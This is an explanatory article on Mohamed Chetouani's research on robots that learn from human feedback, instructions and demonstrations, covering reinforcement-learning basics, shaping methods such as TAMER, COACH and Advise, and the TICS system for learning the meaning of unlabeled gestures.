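# Mohamed Chetouani's research on robots that learn from human feedback, advice and demonstrations

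## Chetouani's research program and the learning method behind it

Mohamed Chetouani is a professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University in Paris, where he works at the Institute for Intelligent Systems and Robotics (ISIR). His research on how people and machines interact includes long-running work on robots that learn from people, as well as work on autism. According to his Sorbonne University staff profile, *Mohamed Chetouani*, he uses machine learning and signal processing to develop tools for assessing and supporting people with neurodevelopmental disorders. A speaker's biography from Université Paris Descartes states that he coordinated ANIMATAS, a European training network for research on robots in schools, from 2018 to 2022, and became president of Sorbonne's research ethics committee in 2019. The acoustician Jean-Dominique Polack has since replaced him as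 president, as Sorbonne University announced in *Jean-Dominique Polack*.

In his work on robot learning, Chetouani studies how someone who is not a programmer can teach a robot a task, and what the robot must do with what it is told.

The idea of teaching machines this way is about as old as artificial intelligence. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) trace it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. John McCarthy then described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told. The first advice-taking system actually built, a card-playing program, required advice to be written in the programming language LISP, which nearly everyone who might one day have a robot at home or in the classroom would be unable to do.

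People can also teach a robot by telling it that what it has just done was right or wrong (feedback), telling it what to do next (an instruction), or showing it how to do the task, either by doing it while the robot watches or by moving the robot's arm (a demonstration). Researchers call all of these teaching signals. A learning program cannot use them directly. The robot receives a nod as a pattern of pixels, for example, which the system has to convert into a quantity the program can calculate with. Usually the designer decides beforehand what each signal means, but in some of Chetouani's experiments the robot has to work it out.

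ANIMATAS applied the same question to schools. *Advancing intuitive human-machine interaction with human-like social capabilities for education in schools*, a report on the project in the EU's CORDIS research database, describes its challenge as "What if children taught robots?" Ana Paiva's *The ANIMATAS project (2018-2021)* lists among the network's aims the development of ways of learning that could handle different types of human intervention and let the teacher act without constraints. That last condition is demanding because a child will not keep to a protocol.

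Nearly all of this research is joint work. Anis Najar is the first author of the 2021 survey and Chetouani the second, and the two did the main robot experiments with Olivier Sigaud. Chetouani and Sigaud have continued to work together. ISIR's *Mohamed Chetouani* page lists a 2026 paper they wrote with Clémence Grislain and Hamed Rahimi on detecting robot failures with models that process both images and language.

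### The overview lecture

Chetouani's broadest account of the field as sole author is "Interactive Robot Learning: An Overview", a lecture from the 18th European Advanced Course on AI, a week of tutorials held in Berlin in October 2021. His 33-page chapter based on it appears in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook of extended lecture notes from the course, edited by Chetouani, Dignum and Lukowicz (2023) with Carles Sierra. He has also presented the material elsewhere. CNRS's *Interactive Robot Learning* (2023) announces an online talk in June of that year to an Aix-Marseille University research group that works on communication and development, and the Paris Descartes announcement gives an abstract nearly the same as the chapter's.

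The lecture explains how machine-learning models use feedback, demonstrations and instructions, with definitions, technical descriptions, examples and limitations. It then discusses the biases that people naturally show when they teach, which matter a good deal for the whole program. For example, if a teacher praises a clumsy attempt to encourage the learner, as people do with children, a robot that treats the praise as an exact measure of the attempt's quality will learn to be clumsy. The lecture ends with applications to interactive task learning, where a robot learns a new task while interacting with a person; the learning of robot behavior; and socially assistive robotics, where the robot helps people through social contact rather than physical labor.

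The survey covers a narrower field than this. Najar and Chetouani restrict it to advice, by which they mean teaching signals that a teacher can give without carrying out the task. This excludes learning from demonstration, which they note already has good surveys. Within that scope, the survey goes into mathematical detail and describes every method in terms of reinforcement learning. The rest of Chetouani's work on teachable robots is hard to follow without that background.

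### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and gradually shifts toward the actions that lead to higher scores. A robot arm could learn this way to pick up a cup from a table and set it on a shelf.

The robot's state at any moment consists of the positions of the arm and the cup and whether the gripper is open or closed. The robot chooses an action, such as moving left or closing the gripper, and ends up in a new state. The same action can have different results (the cup may slip), so the theory assigns a probability to each possible next state. A reward function, which the designer fixes in advance, scores each action in each state. The simplest one for this task gives 1 for setting the cup on the shelf and 0 for everything else.

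Later rewards should count in the robot's decisions, but perhaps less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much they count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. With γ at 0.5, it counts for about 0.001, and the robot would have hardly any reason to set out for the shelf. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

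The robot's behavior is its policy, written π: for every state, the probability of choosing each action. To judge a policy one asks how much discounted reward the robot can expect to collect if it starts in a given state *s* and follows that policy from there on. This is the value of the state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The equation adds the immediate reward for each action to the discounted value of the states it is likely to lead to, then averages over the actions according to how often the policy chooses them. The part inside the square brackets is the action value Q(s,a), which is the value of taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. The robot can decide what to do by comparing action values directly and picking the largest.

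If the robot knew the reward function and all the transition probabilities, it could calculate the best policy without moving. It knows neither, so it has to estimate values from experience, and it does so by correcting itself after every step. Say it was in state *s*, received a reward *r* and arrived in state *s′*. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

that is, the gap between how well the step turned out and how well the robot's own estimates had led it to expect. Now put numbers in. The robot has carried the cup to a point just above the shelf. It gets no reward for this, since the cup is not on the shelf yet. Its estimate for the new state is 1 and its estimate for the state it came from was 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The step went better than expected, and the old estimate was too low.

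The robot then moves the estimate part of the way toward the new evidence. The learning rate sets how far it moves. Here the rate is 0.1, so the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54. With a learning rate of 1, it would jump to 0.9. That would be a poor choice when cups sometimes slip, because one lucky or unlucky attempt would erase everything learned before.

So far the robot has only improved its estimates. In an actor-critic design, one part of the program, the critic, stores the estimated values, and another, the actor, stores the policy. For each action in each state, the actor stores a number called a preference. A formula called the softmax turns these preferences into probabilities, so the robot chooses an action more often the higher its preference is compared with the others. The error that corrects the critic also corrects the actor. In the example, if the actor's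 learning rate is also 0.1, the preference for the move the robot just made goes up by 0.04. If the robot had been choosing evenly between two moves, it will now choose this one about 51% of the time. A negative error would have made it choose the move less often.

Other designs use only one of the two parts. Q-learning stores only action values. The robot usually takes the action with the highest value but occasionally tries a random one in case it turns out better. Policy-gradient methods store only the policy. The robot makes complete attempts at the task, and the method adjusts the policy using the total reward that followed each action. These differences matter for teaching because they affect where a person's advice can enter the learning process. Najar and Chetouani list four places: the reward function, the value estimates, the policy, or the choice of the next action.

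### Why a robot needs a teacher

Najar and Chetouani point out that the main appeal of reinforcement learning is that a robot can improve without supervision once someone has supplied a reward function. They also note that on real robots, learning takes a long time, the usual remedy for this requires an expert, and exploration can be unsafe.

Learning this way is slow. In the arithmetic above, one good step moved a choice only from 50% to 51%. The effect of a success also spreads back only one state at a time. Suppose the cup task takes ten steps and all the estimates start at zero. The first time the robot gets the cup onto the shelf, only the estimate for the last state before the reward changes. The second success changes the estimate for the state before that, and the tenth is the first to affect the state in which the robot began. Until the first success, the robot moves more or less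 at random. Some refinements spread the effect faster, and a simulation may run a million attempts quickly, but a physical arm has to make each attempt in real time, and somebody has to put the cup back after each success.

An obvious way to speed up learning is to reward intermediate progress, which researchers call reward shaping, but these rewards are hard to design. A designer might add a bonus of 0.2 each time the gripper closes on the cup, to get the robot to grasp it sooner. A robot that grasps the cup once and carries it to the shelf in ten steps then collects a discounted total of about 0.55, while one that grasps and releases the cup forever collects about 1.05. Reinforcement learning maximizes this total, so the robot will learn to keep grasping and releasing the cup. Najar and Chetouani observe that designing suitable intermediate rewards generally takes expert knowledge, so reward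 shaping still depends on the programmer.

Trial and error can be dangerous because a robot with no teacher finds out that an action is bad by performing it. This is harmless when the robot is handling an empty plastic cup, but even an occasional random action is too risky when it is handling hot coffee or when a child is within reach of its arm.

A human teacher can help with all of these problems. If the teacher says "good" when the robot lifts the cup, the robot gets a score nine or ten steps before the reward function would have given one. If the teacher tells it to move left, it doesn't have to try right, up and down, one of which might have ended with the cup on the floor. The teacher only needs to know what the task looks like when it is going well, without having to express that as a function. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, Najar, Sigaud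 and Chetouani (2019) make the strong claim that interactive methods overcome the limits of autonomous learning "by ensuring faster convergence rates and safer exploration".

"Ensuring" is probably too strong. Whether teaching speeds up learning depends on the teacher. Someone who gives wrong instructions, or who praises and scolds inconsistently, can lead the robot to worse actions than it would have chosen at random, and an instruction protects the cup only if it arrives before the arm moves. Teaching also takes a person's time and attention, which the reward function does not, and it removes some of the independence that made reinforcement learning attractive.

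For that reason, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani treat autonomous and interactive learning as complementary. Their system learns from a predefined reward function as well as from a person's feedback and instructions, so the robot can keep learning when the person stops teaching it.

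## Choosing a teaching signal and building it into learning

A designer who wants a robot to learn from a person as well as from a reward function must decide what kind of advice the person can give and which part of the learning program will use it. Najar and Chetouani organize their survey around these two decisions, with a step in between for robots that must first work out what the advice means. They argue that the two decisions can be made separately, so a method designed for feedback should also work for instructions, and vice versa. Most earlier research had tied one kind of advice to one way of using it.

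### What the teacher can say

General advice, in the survey's terms, is complete before the robot starts to move. It can be a constraint ("never tilt the cup") or a rule ("if the gripper is holding the cup, move up"). All other advice is contextual, meaning that it depends on when the teacher gives it. If the teacher just says "move up", the robot has to take the missing condition from its current state.

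Contextual advice is called guidance if it is about what the robot should do next, and feedback if it is about what the robot has just done. A teacher giving guidance may narrow the choice to a few actions or specify a single one. Guidance that specifies a single action is a contextual instruction. Evaluative feedback only judges the action ("wrong"), while corrective feedback also gives the right one ("wrong, you should have moved up").

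Suppose the robot has eight possible moves, only one is right, and the teacher never errs. With an instruction the robot makes no mistakes, and with corrective feedback it makes at most one. With evaluative feedback it has to keep trying moves until it finds the right one, making 3.5 mistakes on average if it tries them in random order without repeating any. It then has to search again in the next state. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) express the same difference in bits, where naming one of eight actions conveys three bits of information and a yes or no conveys one.

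Najar and Chetouani place the signals on what they call the exploration-control spectrum. A robot that learns alone and has to explore everything is at one end, followed by evaluative feedback, corrective feedback, guidance and instructions. Demonstrations are at the other end because the teacher controls the movement as well as the learning.

Teaching signals that give more control also take more work. An engineer has to make the robot recognize two signals for evaluative feedback, but one per action for instructions. A teacher who writes general rules has to foresee when they will apply and know what the robot can sense and do. Demonstrating takes continuous attention and the physical ability to perform the task or move the robot's arm, which rules out some of the people who would most like a robot's help. A demonstration may still be the better choice in a fast task, since the moment for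 going left may have passed by the time someone has said "left". Evaluative feedback requires the least skill from the teacher. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that the trainer only has to judge the task accurately and need not be an expert at doing it.

### How people use the signals

All this assumes that people use each signal for its intended purpose, and they often don't. Najar and Chetouani report that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, two researchers on teachable robots, found that people who could only give evaluative feedback also used it to steer what the learner would do next. A teacher might say "good" as the gripper nears the cup, meaning "yes, now close it", but the learning program credits the praise to the move that has just ended. Learning improved significantly once the teachers had a separate channel for guidance. Teachers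 also use evaluative feedback to encourage the learner. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites Thomaz and Breazeal's finding that teachers were less inclined to do this when they had a separate button for motivating the learner.

Bignold and colleagues compared instructions with evaluative feedback. They asked twenty university students with no machine learning experience to help a simulated car out of a valley. In this standard test problem, called mountain car, the engine is too weak to climb the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The experimenters explained the solution to everyone beforehand. Ten students then judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it to go left or right next. All the students had half a second per step to press a key, and they could stop when they thought the car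 had learned or when they were tired of it.

The instructions were about twice as accurate as the judgments when measured against the known best policy. The students who gave instructions also advised the car on more than twice as many steps. Their rate of advice per step was also nearly double, but the p-value was 0.11, so this difference could easily be chance. Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05, citing the small number of participants. Their threshold is also the p-value of the weakest result they call significant.

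The difference in accuracy is much too large to be chance, but the task may explain much of it. Bignold and colleagues suspect that reaction time is the reason. In mountain car the right direction usually stays the same for many steps, so an instruction that comes one step late is probably still right. A judgment that comes one step late is applied to the next action, which is often a different one because an untrained car picks its actions almost at random. Instructions would lose this advantage in a task where the right action changes at every step, and they would be harder to give if nobody had explained the solution to the teachers. The trial was also designed to study the teachers rather than to show which car learned better.

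On average, 66% of the judgments were positive, and no student gave more negative judgments than positive. The experimenters interpret this as a bias toward praise, in line with earlier studies. This is weak evidence by itself, since an unbiased teacher would also praise more than half the time if the car was right more than half the time. But a teacher who praises good moves and ignores bad ones can seriously harm learning, depending on which part of the program uses the praise.

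### Where the advice enters

Najar and Chetouani use "shaping" for any way of building advice into learning. The word comes from animal training. Knox and Stone (2010) explain in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that the animal's trainer reinforces better and better approximations of the target behavior.

Reward shaping converts each signal into a number, such as 1 for "good" and −1 for "wrong", and adds it to the reward:

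R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + H(s,a)

Here H is the feedback the human gave. The robot then learns exactly as before. Because it maximizes the discounted total reward, praise for one action also raises the value of the actions that led up to it.

Value shaping treats the signal as a verdict on the action alone. The robot moves its stored action value toward the signal *f* and ignores everything that comes later:

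Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[f − Q(s,a)]

This is Q-learning with a discount factor of zero for the teacher's signal. Policy shaping leaves the values as they are and changes the robot's preference for the action:

w(s,a) ← w(s,a) + αf

In decision biasing, the teacher's advice affects which action the robot takes but doesn't directly change what the robot has stored. If the teacher says "left", the robot goes left and learns from whatever reward follows. When actions are numerical, such as the speed of a joint, the robot can blend its own action with the teacher's, using a = k·a(robot) + (1 − k)·a(teacher), with *k* between 0 and 1. Bad advice therefore cannot directly corrupt the robot's estimates. But because the robot learns only from rewards, even a perfect instruction has no lasting effect if no reward follows.

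The robot can use each signal once, as it arrives, or it can first build a model of the teacher. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, is the best-known system that builds such a model. The trainer watches the robot and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER uses these presses to fit a function Ĥ(s,a), which predicts how the trainer would rate any action in any state, and the robot picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Knox and Stone (2012) justify choosing actions this way in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. They argue that a person who watches the robot already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the signal is closer to an action value than to a reward.

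A model can stand in for the trainer in situations the trainer never rated, and after the trainer has gone home. It will also repeat the trainer's mistakes. TAMER agents typically learned faster than agents that learned from reward, but they leveled off at a lower performance. Knox and Stone therefore combined the two sources. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) they found that the combination did better than either alone, both over the whole run and at the end of it. Four of their combinations matter here. In each, a weight β sets how much the model counts:

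- Reward shaping: R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a).
- Q augmentation: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a), both when the robot chooses an action and when it updates its values.
- Action biasing: the same sum, but only when the robot chooses an action.
- Control sharing: with probability β (at most 1) the robot takes the action that Ĥ rates highest, and otherwise it follows its own policy.

The survey counts Q augmentation as value shaping, and action biasing and control sharing as policy shaping.

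### How praise can trap a robot

Reward shaping, the obvious method, has a flaw that a small constructed example shows. The robot is two steps from its goal, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The teacher gives +1 for every step forward and says nothing, which counts as 0, when the robot steps back. The discount factor is 0.9.

A robot that walks straight to the goal gets 1 from the teacher for the first step, then 1 from the teacher and 1 from the goal for the second. With the second step discounted by 0.9, its total is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. A robot that steps forward and back forever gets 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, after discounting. Because the loop earns more, the robot will never reach the goal, although every signal from the teacher was correct. A bonus for grasping the cup creates the same problem, but here the reward comes from a well-meaning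 person. The survey calls such loops positive circuits.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, tested reward shaping with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. In Frogger, the program could get stuck in an endless loop if they set the teacher's reward above 1, so they had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the character went back and forth between two neighboring squares until a ghost came near.

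One remedy is for the teacher to give −1 for each step back. The loop is then worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, and the direct route has a much higher value. But the teacher must criticize every step back as reliably as they praise every step forward. The other remedy is to judge each action alone, so that praise doesn't add up over time. Forward then has the value 1 and back the value 0 in both states, even if the teacher never criticizes anything.

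Value shaping judges actions alone, but Najar and Chetouani warn that it can still cause problems when the robot also learns from a reward function. Ordinary action values shrink with distance from the goal. In the cup task, the last correct move before the shelf has a value of 1, and a correct move ten steps earlier has a value of about 0.35. A teacher says "good" to both, but if the robot records both as 1, its estimates become inconsistent, and the usual updates spread the inconsistency to other states. Preferences in a policy avoid this problem because they matter only relative to the other actions in the same state.

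### Two rules for changing a policy

Even among methods that change the policy directly, a small difference in the formula can matter. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), by James MacGlashan and colleagues, multiplies the feedback by the gradient of the logarithm of the policy:

w ← w + αf∇ln π(s,a)

The rule that Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani used on their robot is the plain w ← w + αf, without the gradient.

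Suppose a robot has two actions and chooses the wrong one with probability 0.99. The teacher gives a single −1, and the step size is 1. For a softmax policy, the gradient for the chosen action is one minus its probability, or 0.01. COACH therefore lowers the preference for the wrong action by only 0.01 and raises the other by 0.01, so the probability stays at about 0.990. The plain rule lowers the preference by a full 1, which reduces the probability to about 0.973. The wrong action stops being the more likely one after five such signals under the plain rule, and after more than fifty under COACH.

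A person who has to say "no" fifty times will conclude that the robot isn't listening. However, averaged over the actions the robot takes, the gradient moves the policy in the direction that most increases the expected feedback, which the plain rule isn't guaranteed to do. The plain rule also unlearns a correct action just as quickly when the teacher presses the wrong button. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani predicted that the gradient would dampen feedback in this way, but left a comparison of the two rules for later.

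### How good the evidence for policy shaping is

Najar and Chetouani conclude that policy shaping performs better overall than the other methods. The experiments behind this conclusion are informative but much narrower in scope.

Knox and Stone compared their four combinations on two simulated tasks. In mountain car they used models of two human trainers. In cart pole, where a cart moves to keep a pole upright, the only trainer was one of the experimenters. All the training happened before the reinforcement learning began. On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat both TAMER alone and learning from reward alone, over the whole run and at the end of it. Q augmentation came next. Reward shaping was the weakest and made no significant difference in cart pole, even at its best setting. They concluded that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does".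 They attribute this to the robot benefiting from the advice while still learning accurate values from its own experience.

Griffith and colleagues went further and did not turn feedback into a reward at all. Their method, Advise, treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Let *C* be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action. The probability that the action is optimal is then

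C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With a teacher who is correct 80% of the time, one "right" gives a move a probability of 0.8, two give it 0.94, and a "right" and a "wrong" cancel out to 0.5. Advise multiplies the resulting policy by the one the program has learned from reward. If there are two moves and the program's own experience gives the better one a probability of 0.3, a single "right" for that move raises it to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

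The tests used a 5-by-5 Pac-Man grid and a 4-by-4 Frogger grid, each with feedback of four different qualities. Advise scored highest in six of the eight comparisons with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping. In Frogger, when the teacher labeled every action and was always correct, Advise scored 0.45 and reward shaping scored 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the score for learning without a teacher.

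The conditions favored Advise somewhat. It was given the true value of *C*, while the other methods used settings tuned for perfect feedback even when the feedback got worse. When the experimenters set Advise to assume that a teacher who was correct 80% of the time was correct only 55% of the time, most of the benefit disappeared. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that counting labels still amounts to converting them into values. The objection is partly fair, but the count never enters the sum of future rewards, so it cannot produce a loop like the one above.

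All the methods in this experiment received the same kind of right-or-wrong label, so the experiment compares ways of using feedback, not kinds of advice. Bignold and colleagues describe Advise as a method in which the teacher recommends actions, and they cite the experiment as showing that instructed agents learn faster, which it did not test.

Cederborg and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers, who rated moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. The program then played 1,000 games with each set of ratings. On one board, its average score was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers; on another, it was 354, 372 and 413. The volunteers probably did better because the simulated teacher used only one winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong. The method therefore works with human ratings, at least when people rate recorded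 games rather than a learner that changes as they teach it. The experiment did not include reward shaping or any other rival method.

Together, these results are a good reason not to add human judgments to the reward. They are weaker evidence about which form of policy shaping is best, and all of them come from games or simulated control problems. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, later extended Advise to continuous states. On average, the extended version matched or beat the methods it was compared with, but this test was also in simulation.

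### Silence, and a wider classification

The volunteers in the Pac-Man study were silent about 30% of the time, a case the formulas above don't cover. Cederborg and colleagues tried treating silence as approval, as disapproval, and as no information. Treating it as approval worked best, even when they had told the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They caution that the quality of the recorded moves may partly explain this result. Those moves were better than random ones, so a program that assumed every move was good also did better than one that assumed every move was bad.

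*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. One is whether the person volunteers the feedback or the system asks for it. People tend to volunteer feedback when they are very pleased or very annoyed, so a system should not interpret it in the same way as an answer to a question.

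Other dimensions describe signals that the 2021 survey hardly covers. People give some feedback unintentionally, for instance by grimacing when a household robot mops the carpet. Feedback can also be relative ("better than last time"), so the teacher doesn't have to give a score. Comparisons like this are now the usual way to train language models on human feedback.

Unlike Najar and Chetouani, Metz and colleagues assume that the robot has no reward function and must learn one from people. Their framework translates each signal into a reward value for the behavior it refers to, so advice always enters learning through the reward function. A reward function learned from praise for steps forward, with no penalty for steps back, would still lead the robot to repeat the same loop.

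## Teaching a robot with gestures it has not been told the meaning of

The shaping formulas require each signal's meaning to be defined in advance. For example, an engineer must link pointing left to an action before the teacher can use that gesture. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani object that this takes programming skill and has to be repeated for every new task, since instructions are often task-specific. It also limits the teacher to signals that someone else chose.

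This second drawback matters less when the fixed signals are well designed. *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared three sets of six gestures for commanding an underwater robot. A different group of ten people with no diving experience learned each set, then had three seconds to reproduce each gesture from its meaning. The group with the best set got 56 of 60 gestures right, and the group with the worst got 39. So people can learn a small, well-designed set quickly, but an engineer still has to design it, and people who can't make the gestures can't use it.

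The alternative is to give the robot unlabeled instructions, which are signals that nobody has explained to it. The robot can tell a raised fist from a pointing hand and treats both as instructions, but it has to learn which action each one stands for.

### Where the meaning can come from

In their survey, Najar and Chetouani group the methods for interpreting advice by what the robot learns from:

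- **Labeled data.** People write down the command that each example of advice stands for, and a program learns to do the same. This works for natural language but needs a large collection of examples.
- **Examples of the task.** The program learns from instructions paired with performances of what they describe. This is cheaper, since researchers can film the tasks first and pay people online to describe the videos, but someone still has to perform the tasks.
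- **Reinforcement learning.** The program tries an interpretation and keeps it if it leads to reward. S. R. K. Branavan and colleagues used this method to interpret written instructions for operating computer software.

In much of this work, the program only has to learn what the advice means. A robot that also has to learn a new task from the advice has a harder problem, because learning the task and understanding the gestures each depend on the other.

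Jonathan Grizou and his colleagues avoid this problem by giving the robot a list of possible tasks. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), the robot is told that the person wants it to reach one of the 25 squares of a grid. The person reacts to every move with a signal for "correct" or "incorrect", but the robot has not been told which is which. For each possible goal, it can calculate which of its moves would have been right, and therefore what each signal would have meant. Similar signals get the same meaning under the true goal but often get opposite meanings under a wrong one, so the robot picks the goal that makes the signals most consistent.

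The robot also has to choose its moves carefully. Suppose it is in a T-shaped corridor and the goal is at one end of the crossbar. If it only moves left and right along the crossbar, "the goal is on the left" fits the signals as well as "the goal is on the right and I have the two meanings swapped". It needs to move up and down the stem too, where the correct move is the same for both goals, to find out which signal means "correct".

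Grizou and colleagues tested the method on recorded brain signals from people who had watched a device move toward or away from a target. With the clearest recordings, the program completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps. The standard approach spends the first 200 to 400 steps on calibration, during which the user cannot control anything. In *An intriguing AI paradigm*, Grizou reports a live test in which eight people controlled a device this way from the start. In a robot version, the user could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, although the evaluation used recorded words and a simulated robot. The basic method requires a list of tasks that includes the right one, and a household robot would rarely have such a list. Grizou has proposed extensions to an infinite number of tasks.

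### One step of learning in TICS

TICS (Task-Instruction-Contingency-Shaping), a system by Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, uses a reward function, the teacher's feedback, or both to determine whether an action was good. It doesn't need a list of tasks, but the meaning of the feedback must be fixed in advance, so only the instructions are unlabeled.

In the main test task, the robot sorts objects placed in the middle of a table, moving plain ones to one side and patterned ones to the other. In the simulated version, each of the robot's two hands can move left, move right, pick up or put down, for eight actions in total. When a plain red object is on the table, for example, the teacher might raise a closed fist to mean "pick it up with your right hand".

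The contingency model is a table that counts how often each signal has appeared in each state. It records the fist in this state, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat the gesture the next time the robot is there. If different signals appear in the same state, because the teacher slipped or the camera misread a hand, the robot uses the one it has seen there most often.

The robot doesn't know what a fist means, so it tries something. Say it happens to pick up the object with its right hand, and the teacher gives positive feedback. The task model, an actor-critic learner, raises its preference for that action in that state by 0.1, the learning rate. The instruction model also stores preferences, but for each gesture instead of each state. It copies the change:

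Δp(fist, pick up right) = Δp(state, pick up right) = 0.1

Now the teacher puts a plain blue object on the table. This state is new to the robot, and the task model gives each of the eight actions a probability of 0.125. The teacher raises a fist again. For this gesture, the instruction model gives picking up with the right hand a probability of about 0.136 and every other action about 0.123.

The shaping component then follows whichever model is more confident, measuring confidence as the gap between the probabilities of a model's best and second-best actions. The gap is 0.013 for the instruction model and zero for the task model, so the robot follows the instruction model and correctly picks up the blue object on the first try, unless it is making one of its occasional random moves. Once the robot has enough experience in a state, the task model may have the larger gap there, and the robot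 then follows that model instead, which gives some protection against a misunderstood gesture.

### What the instructions save

Without instructions, the robot has to learn a preference for every action in every state. The largest version of the sorting task has 864 states and nine actions (the ninth is taking a picture of the object), so there are 7,776 values to learn. With nine gestures, one per action, the robot has to learn 9 × 9 = 81 values for the gestures and record one gesture for each of the 864 states. That makes 945 operations, about an eighth as many.

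In general, a task with |S| states, |A| actions and |I| signals takes |S| + |I| × |A| operations with instructions and |S| × |A| without. The saving disappears when |I| reaches |S| × (1 − 1/|A|), which is 768 signals in this task. No teacher will use that many gestures, but a small task reaches its limit easily. With ten states, nine actions and nine gestures, the robot needs 91 operations with instructions and 90 without. The saving also shrinks if a teacher uses several gestures for the same action. Five gestures per action would increase the number of operations in this task from 945 to 1,269.

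This arithmetic assumes that the teacher's signals are always correct and never missing. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani first tested this ideal case with a simulated teacher, on sorting and on a maze whose goal was up to 24 steps away. They ran 1,000 training sessions for each method and reported the 99th percentile of the number of steps the robot took to learn the task, which is close to the worst case.

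| What the robot learned from | Sorting (steps) | Maze (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 503 | 393 |
| Feedback and unlabeled instructions | 103 | 39 |
| Reward function | 2,476 | about 25,000 |
| Reward function and unlabeled instructions | 1,298 | 3,011 |

The sorting figure for learning from the reward function alone overstates that method's performance, since 716 of its 1,000 sessions never found the shortest solution.

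After the 39 steps in the maze, the robot had learned what the gestures meant and could follow them to the goal, but it had not learned the whole maze. The teacher still had to give it an instruction in every place where it had not yet received one. Including these instructions, the maximum number of teaching signals over the 1,000 sessions fell from 568 to 227 in the maze, and 181 of the 227 were instructions. In sorting, the maximum fell from 563 to 159. The teacher's work in the maze therefore fell by 60%, less than the 90% fall in the number of steps.

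The simulated teacher could also see which gesture the robot had recorded for each state, and gave an instruction only if the record was missing or wrong. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani acknowledge that if the teacher could not see these records, the robot would learn just as fast, but the teacher would save less effort.

Instructions helped even more when feedback was incomplete. When the teacher judged only 90% of the combinations of state and action, 784 of the 1,000 sorting sessions with feedback alone failed, probably because a robot that gets no praise for the right action in some state has no signal to stop searching. With instructions, the robot can use what it learned about the same gesture in other states, and 99% of sessions took 104 steps or fewer. When the teacher judged only 70% of the combinations, that figure rose to 160. This matters because real teachers, like the Pac-Man volunteers,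 often give no feedback.

### When instructions make learning slower

To simulate teachers' mistakes and gestures misread by cameras, the experimenters replaced some of the instructions with random wrong ones. In sorting with feedback, making 10% of instructions wrong raised the 99th percentile from 103 steps to 329, losing more than half of the gain from instructions. With 30% wrong, the 99th percentile was 568 steps, worse than the 503 without any instructions. However, 97% of the sessions at that error rate were still faster than learning from feedback alone, so a few very slow sessions account for the high figure. With half the instructions wrong, the 99th percentile rose to 1,011 steps. In the maze, instructions still helped when 30% were wrong (253 steps, compared with 393 without instructions), but not when 50% were wrong (1,756 steps).

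A different failure occurred in the maze, even though every instruction was correct. The robot learned from the reward function alone, and the teacher gave instructions in only half of the states. The 99th percentile rose from about 25,000 steps without instructions to about 67,000 with them.

This happens because the maze often has two equally good moves. If the goal is to the northeast, the robot can go north and then east, or east and then north. Suppose the teacher always gestures "north" at such a point, but the robot has already found from the rewards that going east works. From that success, the instruction model begins to link the "north" gesture with going east. The robot then follows a "north" gesture by going east even in places where east is wrong. When the teacher gave instructions in every state, there were enough unambiguous cases to correct the mistake. In a simplified maze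 with only one best move in each state, instructions never slowed learning, however few there were.

Feedback fixed the problem in the original maze. When the teacher could also reject a move, instructions in half of the states reduced the 99th percentile to 113 steps, compared with 393 with feedback alone. The teacher in effect insists on one of the two routes, so the gesture keeps its meaning. A robot that learns from unlabeled instructions therefore also depends on feedback, at least in tasks with several good solutions.

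### The test on a real robot

The real robot, a two-armed research robot called Baxter, sorted objects on a table with magnets at three positions. A depth camera on its head detected the teacher's gestures. Nodding meant "right" and shaking the head meant "wrong". The camera could distinguish 35 hand gestures, and the teacher used nine of them as unlabeled instructions.

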